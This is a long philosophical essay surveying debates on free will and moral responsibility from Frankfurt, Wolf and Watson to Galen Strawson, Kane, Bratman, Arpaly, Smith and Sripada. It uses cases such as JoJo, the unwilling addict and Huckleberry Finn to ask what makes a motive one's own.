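Frankfurt's claim about renounced tendencies is harder to accept. Suppose a man has developed a violent temper through years of giving in to anger. He now sincerely hates the temper and fights it, but one evening it overpowers him and he injures someone. On Frankfurt's view, he is responsible for having developed the temper but not for the injury. Most of us would say that the injury is a foreseeable result of what he did to himself, and that his remorse reduces his guilt without removing it. Aristotle has the better account of this case, since he thought that a man who ruins his health by ignoring his doctors is to blame for his illness.

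Frankfurt defined free will in the lectures as "a certain volitional unanimity", meaning agreement between the desire that governs someone's action and her higher-order volition about which desire should govern it. He compared this harmony to Spinoza's *acquiescentia in se ipso*, which he translated literally as acquiescence to oneself. Spinoza called it the highest good we can hope for. The harmony is purely structural, so it implies nothing about what the person wants or whether she cares about it. On this definition, someone who idly flicks away a crumb does so with a free will if she is quite willing to be moved by that inclination.

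Frankfurt's claim that the opposition between free will and determinism is a red herring depends on this definition of free will as harmony. Either causes outside our control or blind chance might produce that harmony, so people can have free will whether or not determinism is true. The argument is sound if the definition is right, and Frankfurt gave the definition some support by noting that when a person is wholehearted in what she does and wants, nothing defeats or coerces her, because nothing moves her against her will. But, as in 1971, he asserted without argument that this is as much freedom as we can conceive of, and he did not discuss the objections others had made since then.

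Frankfurt also asserted that determinism threatens our power and not our freedom. In support, he observed that beings who are subject to causes are not omnipotent and cannot design their lives from scratch. This is true, but incompatibilists do not claim that freedom requires omnipotence. The judge in van Inwagen's example would need only the power to raise his hand, and the dispute is about whether he must have that power to be free.

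In 1971 Frankfurt himself held that free will requires some power to do otherwise, which is why he denied that the willing addict's will was free. Rostbøll shows that by the 1990s Frankfurt had dropped this requirement from his account of freedom and required only that people have the wills they want. By the 2004 definition the willing addict has a free will, although nothing about him has changed. Frankfurt's 1969 story of Jones and Black gives him a reason to think that responsibility does not require the power to do otherwise. But he had insisted in 1971 that a person can be responsible without having a free will, so the story cannot show that free will is possible without that power.

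## Whether owning one's will is enough for blame, 1987 to 1996

Frankfurt, Watson and Taylor disagreed about which part of a person is her deeper self, but the American philosopher Susan Wolf identified an assumption they shared. Wolf (1987) called it the deep self view in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*. On this view, someone is responsible for an action if her will governs the action and her deeper self, whether it consists of higher-order desires or values, governs her will.

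Wolf thought the view explained why some people are not responsible for what they do. Kleptomaniacs and people under hypnosis act on desires that their deeper selves do not govern, and small children don't yet have deeper selves. But she believed that a person could meet all the view's conditions and still not be responsible.

### JoJo and the sanity condition

Wolf rested her case on the example of JoJo, which Sider quotes in *Wolf on Freedom*. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small, undeveloped country. His father gives him a special education and lets him watch the daily business of ruling, and JoJo grows up admiring his father and sharing his values. As an adult he sends people to prison, to death or to the torture chamber on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, his answer is a resounding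 yes.

JoJo owns what he does on every account discussed so far. He has the second-order volitions Frankfurt requires, no craving overpowers him, and he thinks his way of life is good. Wolf still found it "dubious at best" that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with such a childhood could have turned out differently.

JoJo did not choose his deeper self, but Wolf denied that this explains why he seems not to be responsible, since nobody else chose theirs either. A woman can step back from the values her parents and teachers gave her and ask whether she wants them, but those same parents and teachers shaped the person who is asking. Adding another level of self-control would only raise the same problem again. Wolf concluded that responsibility may depend partly on being a certain way, even if one cannot control whether one is that way.

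In Wolf's view, JoJo lacks sanity. She started from the M'Naughten rule, an English legal test under which a person is sane if he knows what he is doing and whether it is right or wrong. She defined sanity as the minimal ability to recognise and appreciate the world for what it is, morally as well as factually. JoJo knows that he is having a man tortured, but his upbringing has left him unable to see that this is wrong. Wolf therefore kept the deep self view's conditions and added that the deep self must be sane.

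She thought this also explained why we tend not to hold people fully responsible for wrongs that their own society strongly encouraged. Her examples were slaveowners in the 1850s, Nazis in the 1930s and male chauvinists of her father's generation. The slaveowners seem a harder case for her than JoJo, because they had heard the arguments against slavery for decades and may have refused to listen to them rather than been unable to follow them.

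Sider points out that Wolf's account oddly counts someone as free if her parents drilled good values into her just as thoroughly. The only relevant difference between her and JoJo is that his father taught him something false.

### Praise without alternatives

Wolf accepted that consequence and built a theory around it in *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), which *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”* (Russell 2024) examines in detail. In her theory, responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Suppose a swimmer sees a drowning child and understands so clearly why she must help that she could not do anything else. When she helps, she does the right thing for the right reasons, so she has that ability, and Wolf thinks she deserves full credit. Someone who does wrong has the ability only if he could have acted rightly instead, so the theory requires an alternative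 for blame but not for praise.

Most philosophers have assumed that praise and blame require the same capacities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid discussed an ancient saying that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid said that this, taken literally, praises Cato's constitution and not Cato. But Reid assumes that a man is distinct from his constitution. Anyone who thinks that a choice belongs to a person because it comes from her values will reject that assumption, and if they are right to reject it, Wolf's claim about praise seems right.

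Wolf's claim about blame is less secure, because determinism may leave everyone without alternatives. She gives the example of Rose, a professor who watches television when she ought to be grading papers. Wolf holds that Rose is able to grade them if she has the necessary skills and knowledge and nothing prevents her from using them. She argued that deterministic laws of psychology would prevent Rose from doing so, much as hypnosis or addiction would, but that deterministic laws of physics would not. R. Jay Wallace objected in 1994 that an incompatibilist will ask why a physical impossibility is any less of an obstacle than a paralysed arm. Wolf needs an answer, because on her view blame depends on the absence of such obstacles.

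Wallace's solution was to drop the demand for alternatives. It is fair to expect a professional athlete to catch an easy ball, even when she drops one, because she has the general skill. He argued that we can likewise fairly blame people who have the general power to grasp moral reasons and act on them, whether or not they could have used it at the time. Fischer and Mark Ravizza similarly hold that an addict is excused because his rational powers are damaged, not because he lacks alternatives. Frankfurt's Jones has no alternative, but his rational powers are intact, and he still seems to be to blame if what he does is wrong. Wallace's version keeps the most persuasive part of Wolf's argument, that JoJo lacks a capacity, without her demand for alternatives.

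### Whether JoJo is to blame because the cruelty is his

Some philosophers think Wolf has misjudged JoJo. On their view, to blame a man is to find fault with him, and JoJo's cruelty is fully his own because he has examined it and approved of it. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) defend the deep self view along these lines in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*. They remark that we hesitate to blame JoJo but seem not to hesitate with a real person such as Uday Hussein, Saddam Hussein's son. The people they surveyed also blamed JoJo.

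Their main objection is that Wolf confuses ignorance with incapacity. JoJo does not know that torture is wrong, but it doesn't follow that he couldn't find out. He understands that some things should be done and others should not, but is mistaken about which. His ignorance also differs from ordinary ignorance, such as that of a host who pours wine without knowing that it is contaminated. The host does not mean to harm anyone, whereas JoJo intends to hurt his victims and fails to see that this counts against what he does.

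Faraci and Shoemaker are right that Wolf's description of JoJo does not show that he is unable to tell right from wrong. They also doubt that there are moral facts that a sane person could perceive the way she perceives physical objects. But Wolf's condition doesn't obviously need such facts. Even if morality consists of principles that reasonable people would agree on, someone might be unable to understand why anyone would agree on them.

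They allow that JoJo may be somewhat less to blame than a dictator without his upbringing, because he would find it harder to discover his mistake. To explain this, they suggest that ownership comes in degrees and that his acts are less fully his. This explanation seems wrong. A thorough upbringing makes JoJo's values hard to escape, but no less his. If anything, he holds them more deeply than he would a passing enthusiasm. The difficulty affects what we can reasonably expect of him, and so whether blaming him is fair.

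### Attributability and accountability

Gary Watson separated these questions in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy explains that, for Watson, an action is *attributable* to someone if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value, and she is *accountable* for it if it is fair to impose sanctions on her.

JoJo's acts are attributable to him. When we call him cruel, we are judging him as a person who has adopted certain ends, not just reporting a misfortune from his childhood. Wolf had called this kind of responsibility superficial. Watson replied that it is a core notion of responsibility, and he described accountability as "only part, and not necessarily the most important part" of the idea (quoted on the philosophy blog The Fourth Heaven, 2008). But he agreed with Wolf that attributability and accountability differ.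 Her critics can therefore be right that JoJo's cruelty reflects on him, while she is right that it would be unfair to make him suffer for it.

The claim that ownership is enough for responsibility is close to true by definition if responsibility means attributability. If it means accountability, JoJo is a serious counterexample, provided he really cannot understand what is wrong with torture.

Watson's distinction may also explain Wolf's asymmetry. Praise usually does a person no harm, so we can give it simply for what her action shows about her. Blame often brings anger, exclusion or punishment, and she can complain that she had no chance to avoid them. Dana Nelkin, who defends a modified version of Wolf's theory, also bases the need for alternatives on fairness. If this explanation is correct, the real contrast is between appraising people and imposing burdens on them. We can appraise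 JoJo harshly even if he had no alternative, just as we can admire the swimmer who had none.

The distinction does not explain what makes a sanction fair. Wolf requires that the person could have acted rightly, and Wallace requires only that she had the general power to understand and follow moral reasons. An incompatibilist will say that she must have had an alternative that the past and the laws of nature left open. So a philosopher can agree that determinism makes no difference to whether an act is attributable to someone and still think that we may not punish her for it if determinism is true.

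It is also unclear which kind of responsibility resentment requires. P. F. Strawson described resentment as a response to ill will, which the prisoners in JoJo's cells do meet with, and it would be strange to tell one of them that her resentment was unfair to JoJo. Yet to resent someone is usually to demand that he recognise what he has done, and there seems little point in demanding this of a man who cannot understand it. Wolf still emphasised understanding in 2025. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Susan Wolf Delivers 2025 Mala Soloman Kamm Lecture in Ethics* (2025), she said that reactive attitudes seemed inappropriate towards psychopaths, who as she understands them lack the faculties needed to appreciate moral reasons.

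She added that anger and resentment should not be the main justification for punishment, and gave the example of students who plagiarise. Her indignation fades when she learns they were struggling with the course, but she still thinks they should face a penalty. A state might similarly lock JoJo up to protect his subjects without deciding whether he, or anyone, ever deserves to suffer for what he has done.

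### The Basic Argument

P. F. Strawson's son Galen thinks that nobody ever does, at least in the strongest sense of "deserve". Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, restated what he calls the Basic Argument, which he had first published in 1986. In outline it runs:

1. When someone acts for a reason, she does what she does because of how she is, mentally speaking.
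2. So to be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for how she is, at least in certain crucial mental respects.
3. To be ultimately responsible for how she is, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
4. But she could make that choice only if she already had some preferences, values or ideals to guide it.
5. To be ultimately responsible for the choice, she must be ultimately responsible for those preferences, values or ideals too. She must therefore have chosen them, in the light of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
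6. Nobody can complete an endless series of such choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything she does.

Galen Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. A woman may work for years to become more patient, and succeed. But he argues that what moved her to try and how far she succeeded both depended on what she was already like, which he traces to heredity and early experience.

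He explains ultimate responsibility with the story of heaven and hell. If we had it, it would at least make sense to say that God could justly punish some of us with eternal torment and reward others with eternal bliss. People can understand the idea without believing the story, and he thinks many atheists believe that they are responsible in this way. He concludes that, since we are not, punishing people for their actions is ultimately no more just than punishing them for the colour of their hair.

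This makes determinism irrelevant, but for a different reason than Frankfurt's. Frankfurt thought that a will could be a person's own whether causes or chance had produced it, while Galen Strawson thinks that ultimate responsibility is impossible in either case. If some of a woman's traits came from random events in her brain, she is no more responsible for those events than for her genes. His argument therefore does not challenge the separability claim. It does challenge the claim that ownership is enough for responsibility, because a person can own her choices completely without having made herself.

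He even uses identification to explain why people overlook this. An impulse can seem alien to someone only against a background of traits she identifies with. He suggests that this general sense of identification brings a vague feeling that one controls, and is answerable for, how one is. If he is right, ownership leads us to feel ultimately responsible, but it does not make us ultimately responsible.

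The argument applies to Wolf's theory as well. In an encyclopedia article that appears as The Information Philosopher's *Galen Strawson on Free Will*, Strawson says that people who respond to good reasons are lucky to be like that, and people who do not are unlucky. Even those who struggle to become better, he argues, are lucky to have characters that dispose them to struggle. "In the end," he writes, "luck swallows everything." Wolf never claimed that responsibility requires control over what one is like, so she could agree that the swimmer is lucky to be sane and deny that this reduces the swimmer's credit. To give this reply, she would have to reject step 2 of the argument.

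### Kane on choices that set the will

In *Free Will: New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem*, Robert Kane accepts step 2 and tries to stop the regress. He says that a person is ultimately responsible for an action only if they are at least partly responsible for anything that was a sufficient cause or motive for it. When Martin Luther broke with the Church of Rome, he reportedly said that he could do no other. Kane grants that Luther may have been responsible even if this was literally true, but only if he had helped to form his own character through earlier choices that he could have made differently. The regress ends if some of those earlier choices had no sufficient cause or motive.

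Kane thinks free will requires a particular kind of indeterminism. He imagines a world in which God fixes everybody's purposes but chance sometimes prevents people from carrying them out. An assassin aims at the prime minister, but his arm twitches at random and he kills an aide instead. He could have hit his target, and nothing determined that he would miss, but he could not have *willed* anything other than killing, because God had set his will on it. Kane concludes that some choices must *set* the will. In these choices, the person has not yet settled which of her motives to act on, and she makes one of them prevail by choosing.

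A businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees somebody being attacked in an alley. She feels she ought to stop and call for help, but she also wants to go on because she is ambitious. Kane suggests that she is trying to make both choices at once, and that each effort interferes with the other in her brain, so that the outcome is undetermined. Whichever choice she makes, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

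Galen Strawson objects that indeterminism contributes only luck. If my efforts improve my character, but succeed partly by chance and partly because of the character I already had, he asks, "why am I not merely lucky?" Kane illustrates the worry with Jane, who thinks carefully about her holiday and comes to prefer Hawaii to Colorado. If her choice is undetermined, exactly the same thoughts and wishes might have led her to choose Colorado, and she might then reasonably suspect that something was wrong with her brain.

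The businesswoman, unlike Jane, has strong motives on both sides, so neither choice would surprise her. Kane also denies that luck always excuses. In his example, an angry husband brings his arm down on his wife's favourite glass table. Random events in his nerves make it uncertain whether the table will break, but if it does, he can't excuse himself by blaming chance. And if three assassins have a 50, an 80 and a 100 per cent chance of success and all succeed, they are equally guilty.

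These examples show that an undetermined outcome can be a person's own doing. They are less helpful about the businesswoman, because the husband had already set his will on breaking the table, and we blame him mainly for that. If the businesswoman walks on, we blame her for letting ambition win, though her motives and efforts before the choice would have been the same if conscience had won. Both motives were hers, and Kane says she would have endorsed either result. So she would own her choice whichever way it went, and she could own it for the same reasons if it had been determined.

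Indeterminism adds something Kane wants, since her past had not settled what she would become. He calls such a choice a "value experiment" whose justification lies in the future, and compares the person who makes it to a novelist inventing a character who is herself. Someone might prefer a life like that, but it does not follow that punishing her would be fairer. Her first will-setting choice must also have drawn on motives she got from heredity and upbringing. Kane can say that she is responsible for making one of them prevail even though she chose neither. But that is less self-making than step 3 requires, and Galen Strawson would say it is too little for ultimate responsibility.

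### Whether responsibility has to be ultimate

Compatibilists have rarely claimed that people in a deterministic world are the ultimate sources of their actions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually deny that freedom requires this. In *The Bounds of Freedom*, a later essay, Galen Strawson puts their reply bluntly by asking who needs the "ultimate". On this view, a normal, self-conscious adult who is under no compulsion is responsible for what she does. If philosophers define a further kind of responsibility that nobody could possibly have, she loses nothing by lacking it.

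He agrees that such people are fully responsible in an important sense. But he thinks that ordinary moral thought involves the stronger idea, and supports this with an everyday example. You arrive at a shop on the evening of a holiday to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note, and someone on the steps is collecting for Oxfam. What you do next seems completely up to you, and the feeling persists even if you believe in determinism or accept the Basic Argument. He disagrees with compatibilists who insist that punishing normal adults can be just without any qualification, and remarks that "we may have reached the end of argument".

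The feeling outside the shop is evidence that people think the choice is theirs, but not that they think they created the values they will use to make it. The story of heaven and hell sets a very high standard. One can deny that anybody could deserve eternal torment and still think that a thief deserves a reproach or a fine. The comparison with hair colour also leaves out a difference that matters for these milder responses, since a theft can show contempt for its victim and the thief might have listened to reasons against it. Compatibilists therefore seem entitled to reject step 2 for this more modest kind of responsibility.

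But by rejecting it, they give up the simplest excuse for JoJo, that he did not choose what made him cruel, since nobody chose the influences that formed them. They must either find something that he lacks now, as Wolf did, or explain why some ways of acquiring values undermine responsibility even though responsibility does not require creating oneself. They will need the same explanation for people whose values someone else has secretly engineered.

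## Rival accounts of what makes a motive one's own, 1992 to 2026

JoJo endorses his cruelty and thinks it good, so he owns it by both Frankfurt's test and Watson's. A case like his cannot show which test is right, or whether either is. Since 1992 philosophers have therefore paid more attention to people whose motives conflict with their considered opinions, and two examples recur often.

One is Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes a drug while hating the craving that makes him take it. The other is Huckleberry Finn, the boy who narrates Mark Twain's 1884 novel. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck grew up among slaveholders and believes that helping Jim amounts to robbing Jim's owner, so he resolves to turn Jim in. But when two men hunting for runaways ask who else is on the raft, Huck can't do it, and he lies to keep them away.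 Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong.

Jonathan Bennett brought this episode into moral philosophy in 1974. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, used such cases against theories like Frankfurt's and Watson's. Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement, and they call Huck's kind "inverse akrasia" because he does the right thing while judging it wrong. Most readers think Huck deserves credit for the lie, yet he rejects his motive, as the addict does. If rejecting a motive makes it alien, Huck deserves no more credit for the lie than he would for an involuntary cough that scared the men off.

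Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel doesn't support the lessons Bennett and Arpaly draw from it, especially given the final part, where Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's needlessly elaborate scheme for freeing the recaptured Jim. Clarke may be right about the novel, but the philosophical argument requires only that a boy could help a friend out of real concern while thinking he is doing wrong, which is not far-fetched.

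People seem able to own motives they reject, whether the motives are good, like Huck's sympathy, or bad. Suppose a boy from an abolitionist family sincerely believes he should help Jim, but when the men ask, a contempt he picked up from his schoolmates gets the better of him and he points to the raft. Few of us would tell him that the contempt wasn't really his, so our approval of Huck's sympathy doesn't seem to be why we count it as his own. We therefore need something other than the addict's rejection of his craving to explain why he does not own it.

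### A desire that no deliberator can disown

Velleman (1992), in *What Happens When Someone Acts?*, started from the standard explanation of action, in which a desire and a belief cause a person's body to move. The dinner guest wants a clear head, believes that refusing the wine will keep it clear, and so waves the glass away. Velleman thought this explanation left something out, because the desire and the belief produce the movement and the guest seems to be only the place where it happens. He described the problem as one "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

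He thought the standard explanation was adequate for behaviour in which the person doesn't fully take part. For example, an addict injects heroin although she knows it would be better to resist, or somebody depressed or exhausted goes through the motions. In another example from the same essay, a man who ended a friendship without noticing that he had resolved to says that it was his resentment speaking, not him.

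Velleman looked for what is missing in these cases by asking what a person does when she does take part. She considers her conflicting motives and adds her support to those that seem to give her the better reasons. He proposed that the mental state that does this is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When the guest weighs drinking the wine against keeping a clear head, this desire adds its force to whichever motive seems to offer the stronger reason. Velleman counts that added force as the guest's own contribution.

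Watson would ask why the desire to act for reasons isn't just one more desire competing with the others. Velleman answers that the guest can disown her craving by stepping back and asking whether to act on it, but she can't disown the desire to act for reasons that way. If she asks whether to be moved by it, she is asking what reasons there are for being moved by it, so the same desire motivates her question. She could escape it only by ceasing to deliberate, and then she could no longer disown anything. This stops the regress without a further endorsement.

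It is less clear that the argument explains ownership. Everyone who deliberates has this desire, the host as much as the guest, so it can't explain why the refusal expresses *her*. Velleman could say that her other motives supply the personal content and that the desire to act for reasons merely selects among them. But it selects according to what seems to her the stronger reason, which is a problem in Huck's case. Huck thinks the reasons favour turning Jim in, so his desire to act for reasons supports his conscience, and his sympathy overpowers it. On this account Huck takes no more part in his lie than the addict does in her injection. In the essays in Velleman (2014), *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, action has a "constitutive aim", an aim whose achievement counts as success in action as such. This explains even better why no agent can do without the relevant motive, but the motive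 is no more personal than before.

Jennifer Hornsby argues in *Agency and Alienation* that Velleman should have rejected the standard explanation instead of adding to it. She traces his problem to a picture that Thomas Nagel described, in which every event is either caused by other events or uncaused, and whatever I do belongs to "a larger course of events that no one “does” but that happens". Hornsby replies that an action is somebody's doing something, so identifying an action normally means identifying an agent too. We lose sight of the agent only if we describe what happened in terms that omit her, as a scientist might describe nerve impulses without mentioning whose nerves they are. Adding another desire to such a description would still leave the agent out.

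This is persuasive about the missing agent, but we still need to explain how the guest differs from the addict, since each is a human being moving her own arm. Nagel's picture makes the agent seem to vanish whether or not the events in it have causes, so anyone who feels estranged from her actions when she views them this way would feel the same if determinism were false.

### Policies that hold a life together

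Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are parts of plans, which people use to coordinate what they do now with what they will do later. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) he added that adults reflect on their motives and see themselves as persisting through projects that take time. He used these facts to explain what makes a motive one's own.

A policy, in Bratman's sense, is a general plan for what to do in certain kinds of circumstances, such as never driving after drinking. A *self-governing policy* is about deliberation itself. It settles how much weight to give a consideration when deciding what to do. The guest may have a policy of giving her craving no weight, and a man may refuse to treat his desire for revenge as a reason for anything. On Bratman's basic account, a person determines her own decision if

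1. a desire causes her to make it,
2. she has a self-governing policy of treating that desire as a reason in the reasoning that moves her to act, and
3. she is satisfied with the policy, which roughly means that no other policy of hers challenges it.

He later allowed ideals, such as good citizenship, to play the same role as policies. An ideal gives weight to some desires and discounts others, but it involves no intention to do anything in particular.

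Bratman agrees with Watson that a hierarchy of mere desires only adds more competing desires. A review of his essay collection *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains why he thinks policies are different. In the tradition that began with Locke, psychological links between earlier and later times make someone the same person over time. An intention to visit a sister in June creates such a link because it refers forward to the person who will carry it out. Beliefs and desires may last just as long, but their function doesn't require this kind of reference across time. Policies are general, so they link more of a life together than single intentions do. Bratman concludes that when a person's policies control her desires, the person herself controls those desires.

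Christopher Franklin objects that Bratman bases one controversial theory on another, the Lockean account of personal identity. He also denies that a mental state represents where a person stands just because it helps connect her earlier and later selves. The unwilling addict's desire for the drug does this too, yet he is alienated from it. Bratman could answer that this connection is an effect of the craving but not its function, which seems a fair reply.

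A person can also be estranged from a policy. Suppose a woman was humiliated in love at twenty and adopted a policy of giving no weight to her loneliness. At fifty she still arranges her evenings and friendships by it. She has never formed a contrary policy, so she meets Bratman's third condition. But she has come to see the policy as a relic, and she follows it as if she were obeying somebody else. Bratman turned to policies partly because people can form ordinary intentions through weakness of will and then feel alienated from what they do. Her example suggests that people can feel the same alienation when they act on a policy.

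He could exclude the estranged woman by demanding a fuller kind of satisfaction, but Franklin objects with the case of Kevin, who is torn about whether to devote his summer to philosophy or to his family. In a moment of awakening, Kevin judges it best to choose his family and decides to do so. Franklin thinks that Kevin determines this decision himself, although he is not satisfied with any policy behind it. Franklin argues that an adequate account must cover every self-determined action and must never pick out a state from which the person is alienated. A weak satisfaction condition fails the second requirement because it admits the estranged woman, and strengthening it enough to exclude her violates the first because it also excludes Kevin.

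Policies better explain how valuing something can differ from judging it best. Sartre's young Frenchman, torn between staying with his mother and fighting for the Free French, may value the fight more by giving it more weight in deliberation, without believing that its claim is objectively greater. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a doubt about this explanation. A father may believe that the welfare of two other children matters more than his own child's, and still reasonably value his own child's welfare more. If his valuing is a policy of giving more weight to what he admits is less important, it is hard to see why the policy isn't irrational.

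Bratman's account gives the expected answer about the addict, who has no policy of treating his craving as a reason. But Huck has no policy of counting his friendship with Jim as a reason to lie, and if he has any relevant policy, it is to obey his conscience. So on Bratman's account, his lie is not self-determined. This need not be as serious a problem for Bratman as for Velleman, because Bratman set out to explain self-government, and Huck may deserve praise for something he did without governing himself. But if Bratman says this, he must also concede that some motives are a person's own without a policy that makes them so. Criticism of both accounts continues in Ally's *Action, Reason and Will* (2025), which has a chapter on Velleman and another on three problems for Bratman's planning theory.

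### Integration with the whole self

Arpaly and Schroeder thought it was a mistake to look for a privileged part of the mind. On their Whole Self theory, how much praise or blame someone deserves for an action depends on how well the beliefs and desires behind it are integrated with her overall personality. They are well integrated to the extent that they are deep and don't conflict with other deep mental states, so an action can be more or less the agent's own.

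The theory explains how the addict and Huck differ even though both reject their motives. Huck's concern for Jim has grown during their time on the river. It fits his loyalty and his dislike of seeing people hurt, and it shapes what he notices and remembers. It conflicts with a belief about duty that he absorbed from the adults around him and has never examined. The lie therefore expresses more of Huck than an honest answer would have. But the addict's craving conflicts with nearly everything else he wants.

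But addictions can become very well integrated. Suppose a man has taken the drug for thirty years. His friends all use it, his days revolve around getting it, and he has lost most of his other interests. He still stubbornly wishes to be free of it, though this wish fits poorly with the rest of his mind. The Whole Self theory seems to imply that taking the drug is largely his own act and that the wish is only marginally his, whereas many of us would say that the wish is the best remaining evidence of where he stands. Arpaly and Schroeder could insist that the drug has become central to who he is, however much he regrets it. This view is possible, but it makes ownership depend on how far a habit has spread.

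A second problem comes from changing Huck's story. Suppose he had suppressed his sympathy by a great effort of will and handed Jim over. His motive would then have come from the shallow, poorly integrated part of him, so the betrayal would be less his own and he would be less to blame. Yet he would have thought about it, decided on it and overcome his sympathy to do it. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* challenges all accounts that let an action express someone's true concerns without her endorsement ("enkrasia" means acting in line with one's own better judgement). Cases like the altered Huck suggest that endorsement can be one way of owning an action, even if it isn't the only way.

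Arpaly and Schroeder's theory does not ask how a personality came to be integrated. According to Metapsychology's review of Arpaly's later book *Unprincipled Virtue*, people are responsible for many beliefs they did not form through a self-controlled process, such as those they learned in childhood. Arpaly suspects that her critics want to minimise constitutive moral luck, the luck involved in being the kind of person one is. Galen Strawson would say they are right to want this. Arpaly's position is consistent, but she needs the compatibilist's reply to Strawson as much as Wolf does.

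### Attitudes a person can be asked to defend

Angela Smith begins with lapses and reactions that nobody chooses or endorses, such as forgetting a close friend's birthday or being amused when a colleague stumbles over her words. Friends hold such things against people, and Smith thinks they are right to, because what people notice and how they react reflect their judgements about what matters. On her "rational relations" view, people are responsible for an action or attitude if it reflects their evaluative judgement in a way that makes it appropriate, in principle, to ask them to defend it.

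Smith uses this to answer Wolf's complaint that judging people by what their actions reveal is superficial. A child who fails a hearing test falls below a standard, but it would be absurd to ask her to justify her hearing. But we can ask the amused man what was so funny, and if he has no good answer, he ought to admit a fault. Smith thinks moral criticism is distinctive because it includes this demand for justification.

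Smith's *In Defense of a Unified Account* also rejects the idea that attributability is a separate kind of responsibility. The philosopher David Shoemaker had defended a version of that idea, and Smith replies that what he calls attributability is not a form of responsibility at all. She argues that disputes about the conditions of responsibility all concern what makes someone morally answerable. If she is right, we can't settle the disagreement about JoJo by saying that his cruelty is attributable to him and that accountability is a separate question. His cruelty reflects his judgements about what his subjects are worth, so his prisoners can demand that he justify it. Wolf would reply that the demand makes little sense if JoJo could never understand it.

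The addict's craving persists whatever he judges, and asking him to justify it would be like asking him to justify being thirsty, so it isn't his in Smith's sense. Huck is a harder case because his stated judgement condemns what he does. Smith can say that Huck's lie reflects a different judgement, that Jim's freedom matters, which he can't put into words. She allows that such judgements may be hasty or incomplete. But anyone who argues this way risks inventing an unstated judgement for every motive they want to attribute to someone.

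One way to avoid this is to ask whether the attitude would change if the person saw that nothing supported it. Huck's concern would probably fade if he learned that Jim had only pretended to be his friend, while the addict's craving would survive any discovery. This difference does not depend on what either of them endorses. The test works less well for love. A woman may know that a former lover treated her badly and that nothing about him justifies her devotion, and still love him. Like the addict's craving, her love no longer responds to her judgement, but it would be strange to conclude that it isn't hers.

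### Cares

Chandra Sripada's 2016 account handles the woman's love more easily. He holds that a person's deep self consists of her cares, and he defines a care by four kinds of effect.

- **Motivation.** The person wants the thing for its own sake. A student catches a bus to get to a class that she needs for a medical degree, and she wants the degree because she cares about relieving suffering. Her chain of wants ends there.
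- **Commitment.** She also wants to go on caring. If someone offered her a pill that would erase a passing desire, she might not mind taking it, but erasing a care would feel like a loss even if she thought it best.
- **Evaluation.** She tends to judge the thing good, or to see reasons for pursuing it.
- **Emotion.** Her feelings follow its fortunes, so that she is anxious when something threatens it and glad when it does well.

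Sripada argues that if all this is true of someone, the thing matters to her, whatever she thinks about herself. People can therefore be wrong about their own deep selves. In an example he takes from Watson, a man's puritanical upbringing leads him to judge that sex is sinful. The man may make this judgement calmly and sincerely and still not care about sexual propriety. Perhaps he cares instead about pleasing his family and his church. Anyone who bases an account on judgements has to specify which of a person's judgements belong to her deep self, and Sripada doubts that we can identify them by conditions such as calmness.

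On Sripada's account, an action expresses a care only if the care exerts enough influence *in favour of that action* during the psychological processes that produce it. Suppose a father whose son is missing in Afghanistan worries until he gets a headache, and takes an aspirin. His love for his son is among the causes of his taking the aspirin, but taking it doesn't express that love. A care's influence can be unconscious, and it can produce emotions as well as actions. If a film director who cares only about his own success feels nothing but jealousy when his son wins an award, the jealousy expresses that care even though he never chose to feel it.

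A deep self may contain cares that conflict, and some of them may be bad. Sripada holds that an action expresses the self if it expresses any of its cares. This lets him explain why people are responsible for giving in to temptation. A dieter who eats the cake acts against her care for her health, but her self-indulgence is also part of her self. Huck's case is also easy for Sripada, because Huck lies out of care for Jim, so the lie expresses his self.

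The addict is a harder case for Sripada, because taking the drug brings pleasure, and most people care about pleasure to some extent. Sripada replies that the addict ranks his health and relationships far above pleasure, so taking the drug does not express his self. But Sripada also describes a woman who is devoted to her husband and flirts with a colleague out of vanity. He says her flirting does express her self, because acting from one care is enough. She presumably ranks her marriage above a colleague's admiration, so if the addict's ranking disqualifies his action, hers should disqualify her flirting.

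A better reply is that the woman would stop flirting if it brought her no admiration, whereas the addict might go on taking the drug after it had stopped giving him pleasure. If so, his care for pleasure isn't what moves him. This reply fits Sripada's account of expression and saves his distinction between weakness and compulsion. It also means that to apply the distinction, we need to know how someone's craving works as well as what he values. Some actual addicts may turn out to be more like the flirting woman than like Frankfurt's example.

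### Illness, alienation and degrees of ownership

Critics have long found talk of a deep self mysterious, and some suspect that people use it to evade blame. August Gorman replies to them in *Demystifying the Deep Self View*. People often excuse someone with a compulsion by saying that his brain made him do it. This can't be right as it stands, since our brains are involved in everything we do. Gorman thinks it is a clumsy way of saying that the action bypassed the part of the person's psychology that makes up their agency. If Gorman is right, a compulsion excuses someone because it bypasses their agency, not simply because it causes their action.

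On this view, one motive can be deeper than another just because the second comes from the first. A father's love for his family is deeper than his wish to drive his daughter to soccer practice because it gives rise to that wish. Gorman finds it implausible that anyone has a single, pure seat of agency, and denies that the theory needs one.

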